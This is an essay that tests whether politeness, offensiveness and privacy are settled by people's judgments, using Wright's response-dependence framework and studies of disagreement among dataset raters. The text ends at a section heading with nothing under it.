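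3. The conditions are independent, in that they don't presuppose which things are F.
4. Nothing explains the formula's success better than the hypothesis that people's judgments determine which things are F.

On Wright's account, red meets all four requirements. We don't need an experiment to know that red things look red to normal people in good light, and we can describe the light and the eyesight without saying which things are red. Pain shows why he needs the last requirement. People who understand what pain is are in pain if and only if they judge that they are, but this is because we can't fail to notice our own pains, not because judging creates them.

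Square does not meet the requirements. A square table looks like a rhombus from some angles, so a judge has to view it from several places, and the table must keep its shape in the meantime. That condition presupposes that the table has a shape before anyone has judged it. Wright considers having several people look at once from different sides, which might solve that problem, but square still doesn't meet the first requirement. We can measure the sides and angles, and we trust the measurements over how the table looks. We know from experience, not from reflection, that careful looking usually agrees with rulers.

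Without the second requirement, the concept "square" would pass the test. *Response-Dependence* (Yates, 2008) shows that if the proper conditions are defined as those conducive to judging shape correctly by sight, the formula becomes true by definition.

### What reflection can establish

Wright's worked examples include colours, shapes, intentions and a moral judgment. Extending his test to politeness, offensiveness and privacy takes further argument that isn't his, and the results are less secure than those for red and square.

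For politeness, the formula would be that if members of a community have followed the whole exchange, understand the words and are paying attention, a reply is rude if and only if they judge it rude. This is plausible. If none of them found the reply rude, it would be odd to insist that it was rude by their standards. An etiquette book can't correct their judgment the way a ruler can correct an estimate of length, because when the book and the community conflict, we say that the book is out of date. In *Truth in Ethics*, Wright (1995) makes a similar point about comedy. He sees no sense in the idea that a situation could be funny even though human beings were incapable of recognising that it was.

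"Offensive" has at least two senses. A swear word offends by breaking a taboo, and the formula is as plausible for this sense as it is for rudeness. A remark can also be offensive because it demeans someone, but we can't know by reflection that attentive, well-informed people would recognise every such remark, and the history of sexism suggests that they wouldn't.

Raters seem to distinguish offensiveness from racism. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), raters scored social media posts for both. The scores correlated at 0.80 on anti-Black posts but only 0.31 on vulgar ones, though part of the difference may arise because vulgar posts gave raters less racism to disagree about. The offensiveness score averaged raters' answers on how offensive a post seemed to them and how offensive it could seem to anyone. The two answers were closely correlated, but they belong in different formulas because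 only the first is about the rater's own reaction.

It is even harder to argue that judgment makes something private. People might see nothing private in a date of birth, a postcode or a person's sex, yet the three together can be enough to identify someone. If someone is identified this way, people were wrong to think the details harmless. The view that judgment determines privacy becomes plausible only if the judges know who will receive the information and what the recipients could work out from it.

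### Who counts as a suitable judge

Philosophers who hold that people's responses determine a property usually privilege some responses over others, as David Enoch observes in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. A developer does the same when it looks for good raters. But if a good rater is defined as one who gets offence right, then it is trivial that a remark is offensive if and only if good raters judge it so. It is just as trivial that a table is square if and only if people who get squareness right judge it square.

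Wright encountered this problem with the judgment that a remark by Jones was "culpably insensitive", which is close to calling it offensive. His conditions require a judge to consider Jones's motives and the consequences Jones could foresee, make no error of fact or logic, and give the matter full attention. The judge must also be morally suitable, with the right principles or sentiments. This last condition isn't independent, because it presupposes facts about right and wrong, and it isn't substantial, because it nearly guarantees the correct answer.

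Without that condition, a panel of attentive, well-informed bigots would qualify. Hume addressed this by requiring freedom from prejudice, which he treated as a matter of fact. A developer could try this by surveying raters' attitudes towards various groups, but would still have to decide which attitudes are prejudices. That is difficult without already having a view about which remarks demean people.

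This difficulty mostly doesn't arise for politeness, because we can identify suitable judges by where they have lived and whom they deal with, without saying which replies are rude, as long as we don't also require good manners. For privacy, we can require judges to know who would learn what and what the person concerned had agreed to, but not what the recipient was entitled to learn, since that is close to what they are supposed to judge.

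### The case against gold questions

Developers often screen raters with gold questions, whose answers they have fixed in advance. For *Ruddit* (2021), a dataset of Reddit comments that raters compared by offensiveness, the researchers encouraged raters to follow their instincts. They also labelled about 5 per cent of the data themselves and mixed it in with the rest. They discarded all the work of any rater whose accuracy on these items fell below 70 per cent, and had other people redo it.

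This kind of screening violates the independence requirement because the researchers have to decide which comments are more offensive before they can decide whose judgments count. The remaining raters' judgments therefore can't be what made those comments offensive.

The effect can reach well beyond the gold questions. Suppose half the raters in a pool would honestly agree with the researchers on 80 per cent of items, and the other half on 60 per cent. If raters had to match the researchers' answers on at least 14 of 20 gold questions, about 91 per cent of the first group would pass, but only 25 per cent of the second. The first group would then make up about 79 per cent of the panel. The panel's members would agree more with the researchers, and probably with each other, though nobody had changed their mind or been careless.

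Gold questions have a reasonable defence. Someone who rates a friendly greeting as more offensive than a violent threat is probably not reading, and Wright's conditions include attention and a grasp of the concept. If researchers use only items this obvious, they assume very little. They could assume even less by checking attention with a question about something else, such as what the last speaker asked for. The objection also doesn't apply to a developer that openly uses raters as stand-ins for itself.

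### A message outside its conversation

Raters often see a message without the conversation it came from. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposal for documenting how people label datasets, describes a hypothetical project in which raters score 20,000 tweets for toxicity, each shown alone. According to the paper, the raters would infer the surrounding context and judge partly on that inference. Chew and colleagues give an example of a statement so dependent on context that neither of two raters can consistently give it the same label they gave it before.

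Removing the conversation around a chatbot's reply either changes what raters judge or only makes it harder to judge, depending on what they are supposed to judge. If they are supposed to judge the bare words, the developer has changed the item. "As I said, the answer is no" was a reply to a repeated question, and without the conversation it replies to nothing. The raters may be right about the bare words, but their verdict doesn't carry over to the reply. If they are supposed to judge the reply as the chatbot gave it, the item hasn't changed, but they have to guess at the context, so they aren't judging under the proper conditions. In both cases, the developer has no verdict it can use on the original reply.

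Hume thought critics of a speech must put themselves in the position of its original audience. Showing raters the full conversation helps them do this, but they will still read it as onlookers checking for offence, not as people waiting for an answer.

To judge whether a medical record is private, a rater may need to know whose it is and who else has seen it, but showing the rater the record gives a stranger access to it. If the developer removes the name first, that may also remove what made the record private, and the rater then judges a different disclosure. This is the closest match to the chameleon, because giving the rater what they need to judge well changes what they are judging.

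### Whether something else explains the verdicts

Even if careful members of a community are always right about rudeness, their judgments may not be what makes a reply rude. They have spent years learning what people around them expect, so when they hear a curt reply, they may be noticing that it breaks an existing expectation. That expectation depends on people, but not on anyone's judgment of this reply.

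This better explains most verdicts on politeness, and it fits Thomasson's argument that a group's acceptance of a rule, not each member's opinion, protects the group from error. But expectations may not cover some cases, such as curt software. In those cases, people's shared reaction may settle what is polite, so that judgment fills the gaps in existing norms.

The philosopher Mark Johnston's "missing explanation" argument threatens even this smaller role. As the lecture notes *Wright on response-dependence and self-knowledge* (2004) present it, we can truly say that John believes a thing is red because it is red. If "red" is equivalent to "judged red in good conditions", we should be able to swap one for the other. But then John believes the thing is red because he is looking carefully and believes it is red, which doesn't explain his belief. The same problem arises for "She thought the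 reply rude because it was rude". The argument assumes that equivalent phrases can replace each other inside an explanation. Yates reports that Alexander Miller rejects this assumption for accounts that, like Wright's, don't try to reduce the property to something else. So the argument isn't decisive, but it helps explain why rudeness *feels* like something we detect.

Wright also looks for independent facts by asking what they explain besides people's beliefs about them. Ice on a pond explains why someone believes that the pond is frozen, but also why the goldfish stay near the bottom and why a walker slips. Rudeness may explain why a guest left early, but only because the guest noticed it. A stereotype can affect whom an employer hires even if nobody thinks it demeaning, and leaked medical details can lead to someone losing a job even if nobody thinks about privacy. In both cases, though,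 the stereotype or the leak seems to explain the outcome, and calling the stereotype offensive or the details private adds little. Judges may therefore have plenty of independent facts to get wrong even if offensiveness is not one of them.

Privacy also depends on decisions that are not judgments. A patient who tells a friend about an illness and adds "keep this to yourself" has changed what the friend may pass on. The patient isn't judging that the information is private, and raters who think sharing it is harmless can't give permission on the patient's behalf.

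### If everyone stopped minding a slur

The view that judgment makes things offensive is hardest to defend when judgments change for the worse. If everyone stopped minding a slur, including the people it refers to, then on Wright's formula the slur would seem to have stopped being offensive.

Sometimes that is the right result. "Quaker" began as a mocking name and is now an ordinary one, but the word itself changed, because people stopped using it to express contempt. The case is harder when a word still expresses contempt and everyone has come to accept the contempt. Thompson (2006), in *Moral Value, Response-Dependence, and Rigid Designation*, says that slavery would remain immoral even if everyone came to think it acceptable. Simon Blackburn, whom Yates quotes, says that if everyone came to approve of cruelty to animals, it would show only that "everyone has deteriorated". A slur likewise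 seems to remain offensive even if everyone accepts the contempt it expresses.

The standard reply ties the property to people as they are now. Suppose surgery made everyone see red things as green and green things as red. Many philosophers would say that grass was still green and merely looked red, since what counts is how it looks to people with our actual eyesight. Similarly, the slur would still be offensive because it would offend people with today's sensibilities, and the later generation would have lost the ability to notice.

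Vallentyne (1995), in *Response-Dependence, Rigidification, and Objectivity*, argues that this gives up what the view was meant to defend. He compares it to using "the clear stuff in our rivers" to pick out water. That description picks out H2O, which would still be water even if rivers contained something else. Likewise, if we use today's reactions to pick out some feature of slurs, perhaps that they treat a group as inferior, then offensiveness just is that feature. People with different reactions could fail to detect it, so the reply gives the right answer about the slur by making offensiveness something that raters measure.

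It also gives today's judges special status for no stated reason. People in 1900 could have tied the standard to themselves and concluded that we had deteriorated. Yates describes Sean Holland's related objection that if two societies each tie "good" to their own reactions, they mean different things by the word and only seem to disagree. Mark LeBar adds that it is chauvinistic to insist on our reactions if the other society's are reasonable given its members' psychology.

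For politeness, tying the standard to the present would give the wrong answer. If people stopped expecting men to take their hats off indoors, it would no longer be rude to leave them on, and nobody would have become worse. Hume drew much the same line for old poems. He thought readers should accept innocent differences of custom, such as ruffs or princesses fetching water, but he would not excuse inhumanity because people at the time approved of it. Privacy seems to include cases of both kinds. If nobody minded others knowing their salary, salaries would probably stop being private. If people became so used to hidden cameras in bedrooms that they stopped minding, it would be more natural to say that they had lost something.

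Wright's work suggests another explanation of how everyone could be wrong about the slur. In *Truth in Ethics*, he calls a statement "superassertible" if it is justified at some stage of inquiry and stays justified however much our information improves. A slur that everyone tolerates could be offensive because the case against it would survive any further scrutiny, even if nobody is making that case. This explanation doesn't require a fact that no person could recognise. But Wright leaves open whether moral standards would converge under scrutiny or remain local to a culture or period. If they remain local, a society that accepts the slur might go on accepting it however long it scrutinised its view.

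### How far each property passes

Politeness comes closest to passing. It meets the first three requirements if we choose the judges by their membership of a community, and it partly meets the fourth, since judgment seems to settle cases that existing expectations don't cover. It would fail if people came to accept an external test of rudeness that could overrule a whole community, as measurement overrules judgments made by eye. It would also no longer partly meet the fourth requirement if existing expectations turned out to settle those cases too.

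Offensiveness in the sense of breaking a taboo passes the test to about the same extent as politeness. Offensiveness in the sense of demeaning someone fails, because we can't describe the suitable judges without relying on a view about what demeans people. That alone doesn't make it like square, since Wright thinks that moral qualities fit neither model, and nobody has an instrument that measures contempt. If we could identify unprejudiced judges without relying on any moral view, this sense might pass after all. It would behave much more like square if people agreed to let a definition overrule their own verdicts, such as the one that Cercas Curry and colleagues base on stereotypes.

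Judgment only partly determines whether something is private. Whether strangers can identify someone is a fact that judges can get wrong, and whether the person gave permission is up to that person. Whether a disclosure suits its setting is much more like politeness, and the theory of contextual integrity explains it by the norms of that setting. When those norms don't settle the question, raters could help to settle it if they know who would learn what, and with whose permission, but not if they see only a line of text with the name removed.

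## What disagreement about offensiveness shows

Wright's test relies on reflection about what a word means, while the way raters disagree provides a different kind of evidence. If offensiveness is a single standard that raters measure with some error, they should disagree less as they learn more about what a remark means and who said it to whom. If a community sets the standard, its members may react differently to a remark but should know fairly well what their community finds offensive. If each rater has their own standard, raters who understand a remark the same way should still disagree about it, and each should give the same answer when asked again. If an appointed panel or developer sets the standard, we can predict almost nothing about how raters will disagree, because a close vote settles a matter as much as a lopsided one does.

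### Members and non-members of targeted groups

*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) had 828 American raters judge 6,822 posts about eight groups: Asian, Black, Jewish, Latino, Mexican, Muslim and LGBTQ+ people, and women. A language model wrote the original statements, and about 4,300 of the posts placed one of them in a conversation that was also machine-written. Three members of the group discussed and three non-members rated each post from 1 to 5 for how toxic, offensive or harmful it was to that group. A score above 3 counted as toxic.

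Members and non-members disagreed about 27.5 per cent of the posts. Non-members rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women higher than members did, and posts about Asian people lower. If members' verdicts are right, non-members erred about equally often in each direction on posts about Latino, Mexican and Muslim people.

The 27.5 per cent doesn't by itself show that members think differently, because chance could produce a similar figure. Suppose 75 per cent of Americans would give the same verdict on any given post, and members are no different. A majority of three raters would give that verdict 84.4 per cent of the time (0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25), so two such trios would reach opposite verdicts on about 26 per cent of posts (2 × 0.844 × 0.156). The better evidence is that non-members' ratings were consistently higher for some groups and lower for another, because chance would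 push them up about as often as down.

Suvarna and colleagues call it "missed harm" when only members find a post toxic and "amplified harm" when only non-members do. Both names assume that the members are right, and the test that Suvarna and colleagues ran on trained models can't show that they are. A model trained on members' labels got 75.2 per cent of the test posts right, against 72.3 per cent for one trained on non-members' labels, but the answer key also consisted of members' labels. (A model trained on both sets combined got 74.9 per cent, which is only two posts fewer out of 669.)

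### Better detection or a different standard

There are three possible explanations for the posts about women that non-members rated as more toxic than women did. Someone who believes in an independent standard can say that women are better at recognising a harmless remark about women, and that other raters raise false alarms. Someone who believes in several standards can say that the other raters apply a stricter one. Because the question was about harm to women, a defender of the community view can say that women's reactions set the standard and the other raters predicted them badly. For the posts about Asian people, which non-members rated as less toxic than Asian raters did, the corresponding explanations are that non-members missed the harm, applied a more lenient standard, or underestimated how Asian people would react.

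Any group difference would raise the same problem. Suppose 60 per cent of a group's members call a post offensive and 30 per cent of non-members do. If the post is offensive, members recognised this twice as often. If it is harmless, 70 per cent of non-members were right, compared with 40 per cent of members. If everyone has their own standard, nobody has to be wrong. The ratings are the same in all three cases. The *ModelCitizens* results do count against the simpler idea that outsiders' only mistake is to miss offence.

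One might expect raters who are better at detecting offence to agree more with one another. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) has an example from a different task, labelling emotions in tweets that use African American Vernacular English. Members of the community agreed about anger more than other raters did, with a kappa of 0.71 against 0.50. Whether a tweet's writer was angry doesn't depend on what raters think, so familiarity with the dialect is a natural explanation. But a shared assumption about what anger sounds like could also raise agreement, without improving accuracy. This is harder to rule out with offence, because people dispute whether there is a fact, independent of raters' judgments, to check those judgments against.

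If non-members are only missing information, giving everyone more of it should reduce disagreement. When Suvarna and colleagues put the posts into conversations, disagreement fell for posts about Asian and Black people but rose for the other six groups. But the conversation also changes what raters are judging, since "All Asians love kung fu movies" means something different when the speaker believes it than when the speaker is asking whether it is true.

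### Reclaimed slurs

*ModelCitizens* treats the members' label as correct. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) tested whether members agree enough with each other to justify this. They studied reclaimed slurs, which are insults that some members of the targeted group now use to express pride or friendship. They took 100 posts for each of three slurs, aimed at Black people, gay people and women. All 21 raters belonged to a community that had reclaimed the slur they judged, with six to nine raters per slur.

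The raters said whether each use was derogatory and whether they would want a moderation system to report the post as hate speech, first if its author belonged to the group and then if the author didn't. Chance and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle any number of raters and missing answers. Agreement on whether a use was derogatory ranged from 0.19 to 0.33 across the three slurs. Agreement on whether to report a post by a member of the group ranged from 0.17 to 0.20.

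Some of this disagreement came from missing knowledge, as we would expect if there were a single standard. One post said that women "want a lemonade moment so bad". One person took it as a reference to Beyoncé, while another thought it was nonsense. Other disagreements look more like differences in standards. A trans interviewee didn't reclaim the slur against gay people because they saw it as belonging to gay men who aren't trans. Another person could know all this and still feel entitled to use the word.

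Raters were also all told an important fact, who had written the post, and they still disagreed about what to report. We would expect this if the community were divided or if each rater had their own standard. A defender of an independent standard can reply that raters still didn't know the author's tone or audience. A simpler explanation is that two people can agree that a post is offensive but disagree about whether software should report it.

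When raters supposed that the author was *not* Black, alpha was −0.06 for posts containing the slur against Black people. Alpha, like kappa, can be low when nearly every post gets the same answer, so this value doesn't necessarily mean that the raters were evenly split.

The study had few raters, mainly from networks for AI researchers, so it can't be used to estimate how divided these communities are. It also had no non-members for comparison. But a few clear disagreements between members are enough to support its main conclusion, that belonging to a community doesn't by itself make someone's label a reliable answer key. A developer who replaces a general panel with three members of the targeted group still has to decide what to do when the three disagree.

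### Safety ratings across countries

Raters in different countries also disagree about what is offensive or unsafe. For DICES (2023), 119 people in the United States and India judged the safety of 990 chatbot conversations. For D3CODE (2024), about 4,300 people from more than ten countries judged the offensiveness of about 4,600 comments. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) reanalysed both datasets and six others in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*. They had searched more than 1,000 records and found only these eight datasets that reported both where raters came from and their demographic details.

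They grouped countries into cultural zones using the World Values Survey, a long-running survey of people's values in many countries. They then modelled each rating as the sum of an overall average, the item's severity, the rater's general strictness, and the effects of the rater's demographics and cultural zone. In six of the eight datasets, including DICES and D3CODE, adding cultural zones improved the predictions even when the model already included demographics such as age and gender. But on average the zones reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 4.6 per cent.

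If each zone were a community with its own settled standard, we might expect zones to explain more than that. Most of the lasting differences are between people in the same zone, which fits the individual view. In this model, however, raters differ only in how high they score everything, and each zone likewise has the same effect on every item. A person might score everything high because they are more offended or because they use the scale differently, and a defender of a single standard would count the second as error.

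Individual comments are more informative. One D3CODE comment called the Roman Catholic Church disgusting and asked how long it would take to "wise up". None of the eight raters from secular countries that highly value self-expression found it offensive, but all five from more traditional countries that also value self-expression did. It is hard to think of a hidden meaning that the eight could have missed, so they probably understood the insult and didn't mind it. That suggests they applied a different standard, though someone could argue that they didn't appreciate how much the comment hurts believers.

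To count such cases, Saakyan and colleagues divided countries into four broad cultural groups and looked for items that a majority of exactly one group would probably call unsafe. The church comment easily qualifies. If we start with no assumption about how many people in a group would object, five objections out of five give a 98 per cent probability that most of the group would (1 − 0.5⁶), and none out of eight gives 0.2 per cent (0.5⁹). The probability that the groups are on opposite sides is therefore about 98 per cent. When Saakyan and colleagues required only a probability above 50 per cent, roughly a tenth of items qualified in most of the datasets. Raising the threshold to 70 per cent cut the overall figure to about 3 per cent.

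Some of that tenth must be due to chance, because the method accepts groups with as few as three raters. If half of all people would call an item unsafe, wherever they live, and three people from each of two groups rated it, the method would wrongly mark the item as dividing the groups about 22 per cent of the time. Most items had more raters and weren't so evenly balanced, so the true share of false alarms is probably much lower.

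Different uses of the scale could account for more of the disagreements. On graded scales, Saakyan and colleagues counted any rating above "completely safe" as unsafe, so a group whose members rarely choose the lowest option would appear to object to many items. Only one group found each of 485 D3CODE comments unsafe, and for 289 of them that group was the countries with more traditional values and more concern for economic and physical security. People in those countries may be more easily offended, notice more offensive content, or avoid the bottom of the scale.

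### Careless raters and unclear posts

Raters often disagree about offensiveness even after careless raters are screened out, which suggests that carelessness is not the main cause. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Leonardelli, Menini and colleagues (2021) collected five yes-or-no judgements of whether each of 10,753 tweets about Covid-19, the American election and Black Lives Matter was offensive. They dropped raters who scored below 70 per cent on tweets that three linguists had labelled unanimously. The remaining raters were unanimous on only about 43 per cent of tweets, and split three to two on 28 per cent.

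The researchers chose many tweets that were likely to be ambiguous, so these figures don't describe Twitter in general. When they read the evenly split tweets, they found many that were unclear without context, such as one wishing that someone had thrown "this clowns bike off the bridge". They concluded that raters had interpreted the tweets differently. Different interpretations would explain the disagreement even if no rater was careless, but they don't show that raters have different standards. Two people with the same standard would disagree about the bike tweet if one imagined a joke between friends and the other a threat.

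Raters can also agree that something is wrong with a post but disagree about what to call it. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) reports that in HateXplain, a dataset whose raters sort posts into hateful, offensive and normal, 42.6 per cent of the disagreement was between hateful and offensive. This figure is consistent both with the view that hate speech has a true label and raters confuse hatred with offence, and with the view that people set their own boundary between the two and set it in different places.

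In *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people each rated the same 150 prompts for harmfulness, and they disagreed more about prompts with medium to high levels of harm. This result doesn't help us choose between the views either, since on any of them, people would agree that a plainly harmless prompt is harmless.

### Predicting what other people would mind

The community view depends on raters knowing what other people object to. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people how harmful they found AI-generated images and how harmful others would find them. The 1,000 images were mostly ones on which earlier raters had disagreed. When raters judged for themselves, the probability that a woman would give a higher score than a man was 0.55, where 0.5 would mean no difference. When they judged for others, it was 0.52. For Black raters compared with white raters, the probabilities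 were 0.57 and 0.53.

The community view predicts this if people who react differently still share an idea of what the public finds offensive. But people with individual standards could share that idea too, and someone who believes in an independent standard could say that thinking about others helps raters set aside their own feelings. The question also didn't specify who the "others" were.

In *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) asked raters about specific groups and checked the answers. American Democrats, Republicans and independents rated 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos, with about 20 raters per comment and at least six from each political group. Each rater said how offensive they found the comment and how offensive members of each of the other two groups would find it. The researchers call the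 predicted reaction vicarious offence.

The table gives kappas for the comments on general politics. The middle column compares two groups' own verdicts. The last column compares one group's predictions with the other group's verdicts.

| Who predicted whom | Agreement between their own verdicts | Agreement between prediction and actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans predicting Democrats | 0.34 | 0.38 |
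| Independents predicting Democrats | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| Democrats predicting Republicans | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Independents predicting Republicans | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Republicans predicting independents | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| Democrats predicting independents | 0.43 | 0.43 |

Weerasooriya and colleagues emphasise that Republicans were the worst predictors and the least well understood. The two columns also show that trying to predict helped hardly anyone. If Republicans had repeated their own verdicts when asked to predict those of Democrats, they would have scored 0.34 instead of 0.38. Independents would have predicted Republicans slightly better by giving their own opinions.

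Predictions can also agree with one another and still be wrong. On comments about abortion, Republicans and independents largely agreed about what Democrats would find offensive, with a kappa of 0.57, but neither group's predictions matched Democrats' actual judgments better than chance (−0.05 and 0.00). A developer who hired only Republicans and independents to report Democrats' standards would have seen fairly good agreement, but their reports would not have shown which of these comments Democrats found offensive.

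Weerasooriya and colleagues draw on *Annotators with Attitudes*, an earlier study of how raters' beliefs affect their labels, for the hypothesis that conservatives pay more attention to bad language. In their own data, Republicans marked 94 per cent of the general comments containing one common swear word as offensive, and Democrats marked 88 per cent. If that reflects a real difference, the two groups may be applying different rules to the same words, but the six-point gap is small, and both groups clearly share a rule against swearing.

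For comments about guns, no two groups' own verdicts agreed better than chance, even those of Democrats and independents, who had agreed best on general politics. Yet on all the views, we would expect people to agree at least about crude insults. The low agreement may have arisen because nearly every comment got the same label or because many raters were careless, so these figures don't prove that Americans have no common standard for offence in arguments about guns.

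These results count against using outsiders to report a group's standard, but they don't refute the community view, which requires people to know their *own* community. *Mind the Gesture* (2025) relies on that kind of knowledge. It recruited 268 people from 51 countries, grouped them by region, and asked whether gestures could offend others, rather than whether the participants were offended themselves. To test these answers, a researcher would need to ask a separate sample from the same region whether the gestures offend them. If the participants couldn't predict those reactions either, it would be hard to maintain that they know a shared standard.

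### Separating ignorance from a different standard

To test whether members of a group detect offence better or apply a different standard, a study could give all raters the same facts. It would start with posts that members and non-members disagree about, such as the post that 60 per cent of members and 30 per cent of non-members found offensive. Before judging a post, raters would say what it means and whom it is about, much as raters do for *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context. This would identify raters who understood the post differently.

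The researchers would then give a random half of each group a factual explanation of where a phrase comes from, how people have used it, and what happened to their targets. The explanation must not mention whether anyone finds the phrase offensive. The other half would read an unrelated text of the same length. Everyone would answer comprehension questions, rate the posts again in private, and rate them once more some weeks later.

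If non-members had been missing something, the explanation should bring them close to the members, perhaps from 30 per cent to 55, and they should stay there. If they have a different standard, they should be able to explain the phrase and still remain near 30 per cent, with most repeating their earlier verdicts. People who change their answers at random between sessions are probably careless or undecided. It would also help to tell some non-members only how the members had voted. If that moved them as much as the explanation did, they might be deferring to the members rather than seeing anything new in the post.

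The groups' judgments might also converge for a reason that both the independent and the community views can accept, since learning a phrase's history may teach someone which norm it breaks. If the groups still disagreed, that would show that they had different standards, but not that the standards were equally good. A well-informed racist might still see nothing wrong with a slur, and no further facts about the slur would settle whether that rater is mistaken.

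## What disagreement about politeness and privacy shows

Raters disagree about politeness and privacy as well as offence. Some researchers remove the disagreement before training a model, while others keep it as a record of what different groups think.

### Setting aside the middle of the scale

In *A Computational Approach to Politeness with Application to Social Factors*, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, Sudhof and colleagues (2013) built the Stanford Politeness Corpus from requests that Wikipedia editors had made of one another and requests from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Raters in the United States judged nearly 11,000 of these requests, each two sentences long and ending in a question. Five raters placed each request on a slider from "very impolite" to "very polite", imagining that a co-worker had emailed it.

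The researchers then normalised the scores by subtracting each rater's own average and dividing by the spread of that rater's scores. Suppose one rater gives three requests 2, 3 and 4 out of 7, and another gives them 5, 6 and 7. After normalisation, both sets of scores become −1, 0 and 1. This is a good correction if the second rater just uses the slider more generously. But if the first rater finds most of the requests rude and the second finds them all polite, normalising removes a real disagreement and keeps only their ranking of the requests.

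Next the researchers averaged each request's five scores, sorted the requests into quarters by average, and checked how often all five raters agreed on whether a request was polite or impolite. For Wikipedia, all five agreed on 62 per cent of requests in the least polite quarter and 51 per cent in the most polite, but only 8 and 3 per cent in the two middle quarters. The researchers concluded that the middle scores were less reliable, and trained their classifier only on the top and bottom quarters.

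The method itself produces some of the low agreement in the middle. If five raters find a request roughly neutral, some will score it just above the line and others just below, and they will count as disagreeing. If two raters find a request very polite and three find it rude, their scores cancel out and the request also ends up in the middle. The discarded half therefore mixes requests that nobody had strong feelings about with requests that divided people.

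Someone who believes in an independent standard can defend leaving both out, because measurements near a boundary are often wrong. On the community view, the community may have no settled norm for the divisive requests, and a classifier trained without them can't learn that. If each rater has their own standard, the divisive requests are the most informative in the corpus. Leaving out the middle lets researchers avoid choosing between these views, but the classifier is then untested on cases like the reply that split our ten raters six to four.

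Even for the clearer requests, the average judgement of three new raters matched the original label only 87 per cent of the time on Wikipedia and 81 per cent on Stack Exchange. The best classifier reached 84 and 78 per cent. It did nearly as well as people on the clearer half of the requests, but this does not show that it judges politeness as well as people do in general.

It is also unclear whose standard the corpus records. The raters imagined an office, while the requests came from communities with their own habits. Still, Wikipedia editors whose writing scored as more polite were more likely to win elections to higher status. This suggests that the raters' standard overlapped with the editors', although voters may have been responding to something else associated with polite writing.

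### Age, race and education

In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) kept the differences between raters. For the politeness part of their dataset, POPQUORN, they recruited 506 people from a sample that matched the US population by sex, age and race. The raters gave 25,042 ratings, from 1 to 5, to 3,718 work emails. Some of the emails came from Enron, a former American energy company, and the rest were versions other participants had rewritten to sound more polite.

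Raters agreed moderately, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.43. For the same email, raters aged 50 to 54 gave scores about 0.31 points higher than those aged 18 to 25, and Black raters gave scores 0.19 higher than Asian raters. Raters with a college degree scored emails 0.15 lower than those with only a high school education, and women scored them 0.04 lower than men.

Rewriting made more difference than any of these. The original emails averaged 2.8 and the rewritten ones 3.6, so people who tried to sound more polite generally succeeded with strangers. Americans seem to share a good deal of knowledge about what makes an email *more* polite, even if they disagree about how polite a given email is.

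Pei and Jurgens say that differences like these are "not mistakes but rather valid differences in views". They may be right, but their analysis can't show it. It estimates a single shift for each group across all emails, and that shift may only reflect how generously the group uses the scale. Normalising each rater's scores, as the Stanford researchers did, would have removed most of it. Pei and Jurgens also found that background predicted performance on a reading comprehension task, where raters aged 50 to 54 scored 0.12 higher than the youngest raters on a scale from 0 to 1. Differences between groups can therefore include mistakes, because what a passage says doesn't depend on the reader's age.

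In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) used the same ratings to test eight language models. They asked each model to rate politeness and compared the results with the average ratings of different age groups. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model since superseded, was off by 7.5 percentage points on average when given a few examples, but by 16.3 points for people aged 50 and over. The researchers then collected extra human ratings from the groups that the model seemed to represent worst. This reduced the error for the oldest group to 11.2 points, compared with 13.6 when they spread the same number of ratings evenly.

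Mehrotra and colleagues write that politeness has no single ground truth and that disagreement about it is "constitutive", yet they measure error by comparing each estimate with a group's average rating. A model can be wrong about what a group thinks, but it is less clear that these averages are standards of politeness. On Bicchieri's account, norms belong to people who deal with one another, and people over 50 spend much of their working lives emailing people under 50. When a young employee writes to an older manager, neither age group's average determines whether the email is polite.

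### A free taxi ride in Iran

Communities with different manners provide a better test. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." Under taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, the passenger should insist on paying, but a visitor might think a warm thank-you is perfectly polite.

Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, wrote 450 scenarios of this kind. They took the expected responses from 15 academic and cultural works, and five native speakers reviewed them. In scenarios that called for taarof, native Persian speakers gave the expected response 81.8 per cent of the time, heritage speakers 60.0 per cent, and non-Iranians 42.3 per cent. In scenarios where taarof would be out of place, the three groups were much closer, at 90.9, 87.3 and 81.8 per cent.

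This is good evidence for the community view. The taxi ride was set in Iran and the question was what to say there, so the non-Iranians were not applying an equally good standard of their own. They didn't know the convention, and someone from Iran could have corrected them. The convention seems to consist only of what Iranians expect of one another.

The native speakers' score is harder to interpret. Gohari Sadr and colleagues treat it as a ceiling for models, which implies that native speakers got their own manners wrong in nearly a fifth of cases. Another possibility is that the published accounts are out of date or too tidy. If a community's expectations set the standard, its members' practice should be grounds for correcting those accounts. Each group had only 11 people, too few to settle which explanation is better.

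A standard politeness classifier rated 84.5 per cent of one model's responses as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 per cent met Persian expectations when taarof was called for. The five models tested met those expectations between 34 and 42 per cent of the time in English. One of them, DeepSeek V3, rose from 36.6 to 68.6 per cent when the researchers wrote the scenarios in Persian, so it had learned much of the convention but didn't apply it in English. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) reports a similar weakness, drawing on a survey of norms at 125 sites. A developer who replaced raters with such a model would probably make communities look more alike than they are.

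### Disagreement within a community

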